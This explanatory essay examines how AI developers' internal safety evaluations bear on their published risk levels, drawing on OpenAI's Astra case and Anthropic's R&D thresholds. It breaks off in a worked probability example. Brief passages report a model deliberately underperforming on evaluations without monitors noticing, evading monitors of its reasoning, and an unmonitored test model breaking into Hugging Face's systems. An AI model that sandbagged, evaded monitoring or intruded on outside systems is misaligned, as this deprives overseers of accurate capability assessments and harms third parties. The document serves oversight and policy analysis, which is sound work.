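# When unpublished safety research should change an AI developer's official risk score

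## Background: official risk scores and the research behind them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network, and then publish a rating. OpenAI can rate a model High or Critical in each of three areas of danger. Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish comparable judgements under other names. An official score is the risk or capability level that a developer publicly assigns to a model under its own safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for, what levels it recognises and what each level requires.

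Much of the evidence for a score stays inside the company, at least for a time. Suppose a developer has publicly rated its models High for cybersecurity risk, and its testers then see an unreleased model break into a practice network that no earlier model had managed to breach. The company could announce a higher level that same day, before anyone knows whether the result will hold up. It could first repeat the test and consult experts, which may take weeks, during which its staff may already be working with the model. Or it could wait and publish the new level when it releases the model.

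OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026 with Astra, a model then under development. The company published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. A provisional score is a level that a developer announces or applies because it cannot rule that level out, before it has determined that the model reaches it.

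### Tests, levels and stages

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, in a risk area. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes biological evaluations that cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to the release of the agent, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Some evaluations run automatically on every model the framework covers. Others, which OpenAI calls deep dives, may involve human experts, laboratory studies or outside testers. An evaluation counts as unpublished while the developer has the result but has not made it public, even if the model is already on sale.

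A threshold is a described capability that moves a model to a higher risk level. Two OpenAI models from mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, stayed below the Critical level. OpenAI reported that they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits (working methods of attacking a flaw) but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by themselves.

The threshold is written in words and the test result is usually a number, so someone has to judge whether the result meets the threshold. For its automated tests, OpenAI sets in advance a level of performance that suggests a model may have crossed the threshold, but it makes the decision based on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI also treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because attackers with better tools may get more out of the model than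 the testers did.

Safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits and security against theft, reduce the danger from a model's capabilities. Residual risk is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. A model may be able to help a novice make a known pathogen and still pose little residual risk, if it reliably refuses and monitoring catches the few users who get around the refusals. OpenAI's levels now measure capability. The company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and it judges the safeguards separately. A change in the safeguards therefore changes the residual risk but not the level.

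OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, environments with tight limits on what it can reach. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment, or release, makes it available to people outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, which existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations.

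A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards, and developers usually publish it when they release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. A model thus has a separate score for each danger and no overall grade.

Developers can also amend a card after release, so they can use it to publish results that arrive between releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 at the Critical level in cybersecurity, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). On 22 September it amended the model's card to add results from updated evaluations of alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as its makers intend (OpenAI, 2026).

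### The three developers' scales

OpenAI reserves its levels for severe harm. By the definition that OpenAI gives, that means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. High means that a model significantly widens an existing route to such harm. Critical means a meaningful risk of a new kind of route, one with no ready precedent. The thresholds in the April 2025 version of the framework, in shortened form, are these:

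| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with tools and equipment attached, completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
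| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Improves itself through fully automated AI research |

At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release and suitable security while it develops the model. If the model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour when using it internally on a large scale. At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whatever its plans for release, and the 2025 text commits it to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet that standard.

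In its first years, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) was organised around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered packages of safeguards. Once a model crossed certain capability thresholds, Anthropic had to move up to the ASL-3 standards, one for security and another for deployment.

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. The ASL labels last appear in the company's change log entry for May 2025, and the entries since the rewrite deal with thresholds for particular threats. The threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic revised in May 2026, concerns the production of novel weapons. The threshold for AI research concerns AI that doubles the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet it.

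An official score at Anthropic is thus a set of determinations, one for each threat, of whether a model has crossed a threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but conceded that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like. Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which are public assessments of all the company's deployed models together.

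Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Google DeepMind calls each of these thresholds "critical", whereas OpenAI uses the word only for the higher of its two, so it need not mean the same degree of danger in both companies' documents. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024 and the third, which added a level for harmful manipulation, in September 2025. The company also runs early-warning evaluations, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level.

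### The history of OpenAI's Scorecard

OpenAI at first planned to update its risk scores as its research progressed. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), it promised a "dynamic (i.e., frequently updated)" Scorecard covering four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The Scorecard would rate the risk in each category before and after safeguards as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was High or lower.

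The inputs OpenAI listed for its Scorecard included evaluations, the latest research, misuse it had observed, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm) and information from other teams in the company. It planned to test models before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Neither the inputs nor the testing depended on a release. The governance rules in OpenAI (2023) also required the Preparedness team, which was responsible for keeping the Scorecard current, to report monthly to the company's leadership and board.

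The plan was vaguer about what outsiders would get. It contained only a sample Scorecard with no real results, and its rule on visibility covered the board and OpenAI's staff. In practice, the company published its findings alongside its releases. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists GPT-4o, o1, deep research and GPT-4.5 as examples.

That announcement, in April 2025, brought the written policy into line with the practice. OpenAI renamed the Scorecard the Capabilities Report, which collects a model's test results and goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of safety leaders. The company committed to publishing its findings with each frontier release. Testing under the framework also covered powerful agents used only within OpenAI and, where forecasts pointed to severe risk, versions of a model still in development. A model could therefore go through the whole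 procedure without a clear commitment from OpenAI to publish the result.

The revision also changed what a score meant. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no operational part, and removed persuasion from the framework. It moved the assessment of risk after safeguards into a separate Safeguards Report. It also lowered the threshold for Critical in cybersecurity. In 2023 a model could qualify by developing exploits for unknown flaws across all software projects, but from 2025 doing so in many hardened critical systems was enough. Comparing scores from different years therefore requires knowing which version of the framework each was assigned under.

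In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Pressure for a larger change came in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model, which its chief scientist said was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The evidence on Astra followed within weeks.

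On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind the original Scorecard in July, along with OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

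In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any model reached the Critical level. However, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, it used the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. No new version seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, describes a framework the company was still developing for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about risk. OpenAI wants to require them before a frontier training run continues. Its *Safety* page for 7 October to 9 November lists a revised Model Spec (the company's rules for how its models should behave) and an addendum to the Astra system card, but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from autumn 2026, proposes thresholds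 that all developers would share, based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. For now, OpenAI's own scale is still High and Critical, as the company defined them in April 2025.

### Four questions about an internal finding

Now that the testers have watched a model break into the practice network, their company has four questions to answer, and answering one does not settle the others.

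A break-in clearly bears on the score, since OpenAI's cybersecurity levels describe the ability to attack. It is less clear whether the failures that OpenAI saw in its model for long tasks do, because a tendency to take unwanted actions is not itself one of the capabilities on the scale. Even a relevant finding may be too weak to change the score if it rests on a single test. The model may have succeeded only because someone built the practice network badly, or failed only because the testers did not bring out its full ability.

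The testers know the result best, but at OpenAI the company's leadership makes the final decision on whether a finding changes the official risk score, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. When the public should learn of the finding is a separate question, because a developer can accept it, treat the model as more dangerous and tighten its safeguards the same day, yet publish nothing for months.

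## Which internal findings bear on a score

Even a sound, repeatable and alarming test result gives a developer no reason to change an official score if the score measures something else. The company whose model broke into the practice network therefore has to establish that the result is relevant to the score before it asks whether one break-in is strong enough evidence. A result may be irrelevant for four reasons. The testers may have used a different model from the one that was scored, or the same model in a different configuration. The result may concern a danger that the developer does not score, or it may concern a scored danger but measure something other than what the threshold describes.

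### The same model

An official score applies to a particular model. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it noted that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The new evidence came from tests of Astra and was not a reason to raise Sol's level.

Reassuring results are also limited to the models they cover. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the conclusions about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In a footnote to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR warns that those conclusions apply only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so not to Claude Mythos Preview.

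The check is harder to apply to versions of a single model. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model at successive points in its training, and they tune special variants for testing. One common variant, known as "helpful-only", almost never refuses a request. A result from this variant can bear on the released model's score, because an attacker who gets around the released model's refusals will have something close to the helpful-only variant. In 2023 OpenAI also planned to test versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, which it called the "worst known case". Under its 2025 text, such tuning depends on the access that outsiders will have. For example, OpenAI would fine-tune a model in testing if it meant to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, since anyone could then fine-tune it too.

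Sometimes testing a different variant of a model doesn't change the conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which the model predicts how small changes to a protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, both well below the 0.60 that OpenAI had set as a sign of Critical biological capability.

If OpenAI has found that a model does not reach High, it ordinarily requires no further safety measures for versions that it distils or fine-tunes from that model, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. An internal test that shows such a gain is therefore relevant even when the new version looks like a minor update, because OpenAI can no longer rely on the original model's result.

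### The same configuration

A model's score on a test depends on whether its safeguards are switched on. One of OpenAI's biological evaluations for Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, and 80% is the threshold that suggests High capability. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many questions in full. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score was 90%.

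The two figures correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so refusals and partial answers account for the difference of 16. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Astra would have scored 38 out of 44 by that method, or about 86%, which is also above the mark. A developer that relied on the raw figure would have treated refusals as a lack of capability. OpenAI's method can overstate capability, because a model that refuses more often will score higher. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's biological scores to safety training rather than new capability.

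The target's defences matter too. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser without human guidance. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. The Critical threshold concerns hardened systems, so this result did not yet match it. OpenAI then asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The testers with the practice network should also check whether their network had the defences that the threshold assumes.

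#### Scores before and after safeguards

OpenAI's 2023 Scorecard gave each danger two scores, and OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations for both. The pre-mitigation score came from versions of the model without safeguards, and it determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model against theft and which safeguards it had to develop. The post-mitigation score came from the model with its safeguards, and it determined whether OpenAI could release the model or develop it further.

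A finding could change a model's pre-mitigation score without changing its post-mitigation score. Suppose testers switch off a model's refusals and find that it can now plan an attack it previously could not. Its pre-mitigation score rises from Medium to High. If the refusals are reliable, or OpenAI offers the model only to trusted users, its post-mitigation score may stay at Medium, and OpenAI could still release it.

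If someone discovers a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals, the model's pre-mitigation score stays the same because the model has gained no new ability. But its post-mitigation score may rise to High, which would have blocked the release under the 2023 rules.

Since 2025, OpenAI has assigned levels only to capability, so a jailbreak no longer changes a score but bears on the Safeguards Report. OpenAI has committed to checking any reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, and to reviewing whether they are still sufficient. A serious safeguard failure could therefore delay a release without changing the published level.

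Some findings about safeguards bear on the score indirectly. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI's scale doesn't cover this ability, but it makes a low score less reliable if the score assumes the model tried its best. OpenAI's framework calls for test methods that overcome such underperformance, or else for a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities. The problem matters little for Astra's cybersecurity score, which is already at the highest level, but matters more for its AI self-improvement score, which OpenAI places below High.

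### The same risk category

Persuasion is an example of what happens when a developer has no score for a danger. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model scored Medium if it was about as persuasive as typical human writing or conversation, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A High model had the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent", enough to affect elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest.

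In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category. It now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria: there is a plausible route to harm, OpenAI can measure the capability, the harm is severe, the harm could not have happened in that form without frontier AI, and the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit these criteria and argued that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

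Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but he did not think this excused OpenAI, especially if a model met the old definition of Critical.

In June 2026 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford published the kind of study the old category would have covered. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. On the 2023 scale this would have been strong evidence that the systems exceeded Medium, since debate champions are far more persuasive than a typical person. It would not have settled whether they reached High, because persuading individuals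 in an experiment is not the same as swaying a country.

OpenAI has no persuasion score that such a result could change, even if its own staff had obtained the result and kept it private. Google DeepMind's framework has included harmful manipulation since September 2025, so the result would be relevant to an existing level there.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on legal requirements, lists harmful manipulation as a risk, so persuasion is again a risk category at OpenAI. The framework defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

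OpenAI refers to unpublished work most directly in the same document, where it writes that its risk assessment "draws on our own internal research and signals". The 2025 Preparedness Framework uses the same wording in its passage on choosing which dangers to track, where OpenAI also says that it reviews its categories when it learns significant new information. An internal finding that fits no existing category can therefore be a reason to add one. A strong internal result on persuasion could lead OpenAI to reconsider its 2025 decision not to track persuasion, even though it could not raise any current score.

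Unwanted behaviour, such as the failures of OpenAI's model for long tasks, is a harder case because the Preparedness Framework gives it no level. The Framework only lists related abilities, such as undermining safeguards and acting for long periods without direction, as areas for research. If a model is already High or Critical in a scored category, such as cybersecurity, unwanted behaviour affects what OpenAI must show about its safeguards. It can also stop a release, as the Wall Street Journal reported of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

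The legal framework comes closer to scoring it. One condition for the second tier of loss of control is that a model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI's findings on Astra's ability to evade monitors bear directly on that tier. But OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for risks related to AI self-improvement.

### The same threshold

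A finding about the right model and the right danger may still not measure what the threshold describes. In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models "lead". The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also launched in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI.

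These two statements are compatible because the index and the threshold measure different things. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways for a model to cross the threshold for AI research. The first is substitution, where Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The second is acceleration, where Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

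| Condition | What an index of 26% shows | What would meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution: Claude can replace all the researchers and engineers | Claude leads about a quarter of the work, with people supervising | An index near 100%, with evidence that Claude no longer needs the people |
| Substitution: the cost is within a factor of five | The index does not measure cost | A comparison of the cost of Claude's work with that of the staff |
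| Acceleration: capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate | The index does not measure the rate of improvement | Capability tests that show a doubling, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |
| Acceleration: automation is a substantial cause | Claude's growing role makes this more plausible | A rising index alongside the doubling, and no better explanation in extra staff or computing power |

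No index result could by itself meet the acceleration condition. Even a result of 100% would meet the substitution condition only with the further evidence on supervision and cost.

Doubling the rate of progress is also a more demanding standard than it sounds, because improvements multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, a company would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (nine times nine). An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

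If Claude's 26% of the work took no time at all, and people did the rest one step after another at their old pace, the research would take 74% of the time it took before, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. Under these assumptions, Claude's share would have to reach half before the speed doubled. Claude also helps with work that people lead, which makes the true figure higher, but experiments have to wait for computing power, which makes it lower. The index therefore neither shows nor rules out that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

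Other internal figures have similar limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but an engineer who has Claude write the code may still spend most of the day deciding what to build. A judgement in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is more relevant. The company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But this too concerns the speed of research, and Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

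The index bears more directly on a different threshold in the same policy. That threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have enough independence and capacity for deception to carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is good evidence of growing reliance, whatever it shows about speed.

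On 6 September 2026, three days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (2026). It said that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks while staying in charge. Some of these tasks would take an experienced person several days. Fortune (2026) also noted that the claim relied on OpenAI's own metrics. In the system card, however, OpenAI had placed Astra below High in AI self-improvement.

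An intern who needs direction falls short of the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's definition of High, so both statements can be true. But OpenAI's case is closer than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's threshold and much of its internal evidence both concern the effect on researchers' work.

By mid-August, coding agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But a person had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work, and OpenAI did not expect overall progress to keep pace with agent use.

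OpenAI based the score on five evaluations of particular skills. In the one closest to daily research, a model has to find 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra found 32 of them (78.05%), which was below OpenAI's mark for High. OpenAI can repeat these tests on each new model, but none of them measures how much work its researchers hand over to the model. The card's section on self-improvement also leaves out the figures on daily use. Those figures are relevant to the threshold as OpenAI worded it, and outsiders would understand the score better if OpenAI explained why the figures fall short of High.

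The two companies would also treat the same acceleration differently. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is whether a model produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires progress to double because of AI. The baselines differ, so the comparison is rough. But a company that had clearly met Anthropic's threshold could still be far from OpenAI's Critical level.

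### The objection to narrow thresholds

All four checks give a developer reasons to leave a score unchanged, and the developer writes the definitions that the checks rely on. Critics object that the developer can therefore choose definitions that keep unfavorable findings from affecting its scores.

METR (2026) raised a version of this objection in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report. It did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. It gave little weight to a survey of how staff used the models, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. It also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. The index published four months later is evidence of this kind of partial automation. Anthropic's acceleration condition covers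 progress short of full automation, but only once the rate has doubled.

OpenAI's thresholds have drawn similar criticism. A LessWrong post, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, argues that the Critical level for self-improvement comes too late, because a model may meet it only once it does AI research better than the best humans. The post proposes a halt once models can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person two months, with an independent body deciding when that has happened. By contrast, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* defends the High level for self-improvement, arguing that models below it are not frightening in that category. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz makes the more general complaint that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem, which it cannot do if it drops the category.

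A risk score that reflects every concern loses its meaning. OpenAI's staff use its risk levels to determine which safeguards are needed, and cybersecurity safeguards would do little about a model that is too good at political persuasion. If OpenAI raised the cybersecurity level because of a persuasion study, readers could no longer tell what "Critical" meant or compare Astra's score with GPT-5.6 Sol's.

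This is a good reason to keep a finding out of a score that measures something else, but it doesn't justify leaving the finding unscored. A developer can add a category, or a lower threshold in an existing one, without changing the present definitions. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with less demanding safeguards. If one of these thresholds concerned the share of research that Claude leads, the index could change a score without Anthropic stretching the meaning of the current threshold.

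The objection is strongest when a company narrows a definition while holding a result that would have met the old one. OpenAI removed persuasion fourteen months before the AISI and Oxford study appeared, so it was not responding to that study. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough to cross the threshold. That change is harder for outsiders to assess, because they would need to know what productivity gains the company had measured when it made the change.

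## How strong an internal finding must be

After confirming that a finding concerns the right model, danger and threshold, a developer still has to judge how strong the evidence is. A single break-in to a practice network makes it more likely that the model is Critical, but does not prove it. The developer need not wait for certainty before informing the public, because it can limit its statement to what the evidence supports.

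### Approaching, cannot rule out, reached

The mildest statement is that a developer's models are approaching a capability level. OpenAI said this about biology in June 2025, when it described the safeguards, testing and outside expertise it was preparing before its models reached High. Google DeepMind's early-warning evaluations serve the same purpose. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the level itself. Such a warning concerns later models, or later versions of the same model, so it does not change the official score.

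When a developer says it cannot rule out a risk level, it is describing a model it already has. The score is provisional, and a company could honestly give it whether it thought the chance that the model had passed the threshold was 10% or 60%. OpenAI gave no probability for Astra.

A developer makes a stronger claim when it determines that a model reaches a level than when it gives a preliminary assessment. It needs evidence that the model can do what the threshold describes, and it can no longer answer critics by saying that its assessment is preliminary.

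Readers can easily mistake a provisional score for a final one. Three days after OpenAI's announcement about Astra, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that the company was still deciding whether to classify the model as Critical.

### Astra in August and September 2026

In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal evaluations of Astra showed large advances in cybersecurity and in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software by itself over many steps. After considering these results and expert assessments, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. It published this conclusion the next day.

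The announcement defined the threshold and listed the company's precautions, but it named no test and gave no scores. OpenAI's actions showed outsiders how seriously it took the evidence. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and set up monitoring of the model's reasoning during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company would also slow Astra's development, and quoted a White House official saying that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. On 18 August, according to Axios, a significant number of research workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold.

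OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began the release on 3 September. The provisional score had lasted 25 days. Some of the evidence OpenAI published in September added much more to the case than the rest.

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench was the most striking result, but it added the least evidence about whether the model had reached the Critical threshold. ExploitBench is a public benchmark that measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, while the Critical threshold concerns flaws that nobody has reported yet. Astra got a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, so the test was too easy to show where the model's ability ends. OpenAI also warned that the result might have been inflated by contamination, meaning that Astra may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task,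 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one.

OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious flaws in the same component, which had become public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's score relative to Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|
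| Public ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | 1.3 times |
| New set, June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% | 3.4 times |

The new set showed that the perfect score had overstated what Astra could do with unfamiliar flaws. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress while OpenAI reports the new results as completed attacks. But Astra still had a large lead over Sol, which could not be due to Astra remembering published flaws. During the test Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This was closer to the threshold than anything in the score, although two flaws in one component fall far short of "many hardened real-world critical systems".

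Two other automated tests addressed parts of that gap. In Sandbox Bench, which OpenAI built from software similar to that in its own systems, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one. All but one of the flaws involved were previously unknown, so the test offered some evidence of breadth. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, and Sol solved 68.7%. The programs came from private developers, which makes memorisation unlikely, but the test measures a skill that attackers use rather than an attack itself.

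The expert-led assessments matched the threshold's wording most closely. OpenAI's experts could step in for safety and to check results, but they could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra's targets were the browser whose public version it eventually attacked successfully and a hardened operating system, which it gained full control of within 12 hours. After these tests, it was hard to argue that Astra needed human guidance or could only break artificial targets.

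Even so, OpenAI had to use judgement to decide that the threshold was met. It described expert-led attacks on two products, and Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI said it based the designation on all of its evidence together. It also treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a reason to accept somewhat less than a literal demonstration across many systems. The September designation rested on much stronger evidence than the August statement, but some uncertainty remained.

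### Earlier precautionary levels

Developers had applied levels as a precaution before Astra.

| Date | Model | What the developer applied | What it had not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections | That the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons that requires them |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | That it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm |
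| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | That it could automate whole cyberattacks |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Stricter controls and a statement that Critical could not be ruled out | That it met either condition for Critical |

In the first three cases, the developer applied the precaution when it released the model. For Astra, OpenAI announced the precaution almost four weeks before release, while the model was still in development.

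In all four decisions, the company acted without proof that the model was above the threshold, because it could not show that the model was below it. Anthropic said it was adopting the safeguards before finishing its assessment of Claude Opus 4, partly because ruling out the danger had become harder than it was for earlier models.

Precautions are more disruptive at higher risk levels. OpenAI's Critical level, for example, requires safeguards during development as well as before release, so a mistaken Critical score can interrupt research that a mistaken High score would not. How much evidence a developer should require therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

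### A rule for raising a score

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability p that its model has passed a threshold. Let c be the harm from a false alarm, where the developer raises the score but the model has not passed, and let L be the harm from a missed danger, where the developer leaves the score alone but the model has passed.

The expected cost of raising the score is (1 − p) × c. The expected cost of leaving it alone is p × L. The developer does better to raise the score when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, and this is true whenever

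p > c / (c + L).

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should raise the score once the probability of danger exceeds 50%. If a missed danger is four times as bad (L = 4c), the cut-off is 20%. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%.

Astra illustrates what belongs in c. OpenAI delayed research and postponed a release. Constantin put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the safeguards might also slow or stop users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

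The harm to people who defend computer systems may be larger. Security teams often build a small demonstration attack to find out whether a flaw is serious. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such demonstrations with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted defenders. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November that OpenAI's researchers had used a later model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. If a developer restricts a model because of a false alarm, flaws like these stay unfixed for longer.

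L can be far larger, since OpenAI's levels concern only severe harm. But a model can pass a threshold without anyone using it to cause a catastrophe, so L is the harm that a correct score would have prevented, multiplied by the chance that it would otherwise have happened. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse is relatively low-stakes while the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the developer could then withdraw the model. If that is right, L is smaller for ordinary misuse. The argument does not apply if someone steals the model, or if the model takes harmful actions inside the company.

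#### A worked example

The rule needs a probability, which the developer has to update as results come in. The standard method is to multiply the developer's current odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if the model has crossed the threshold than if it has not.

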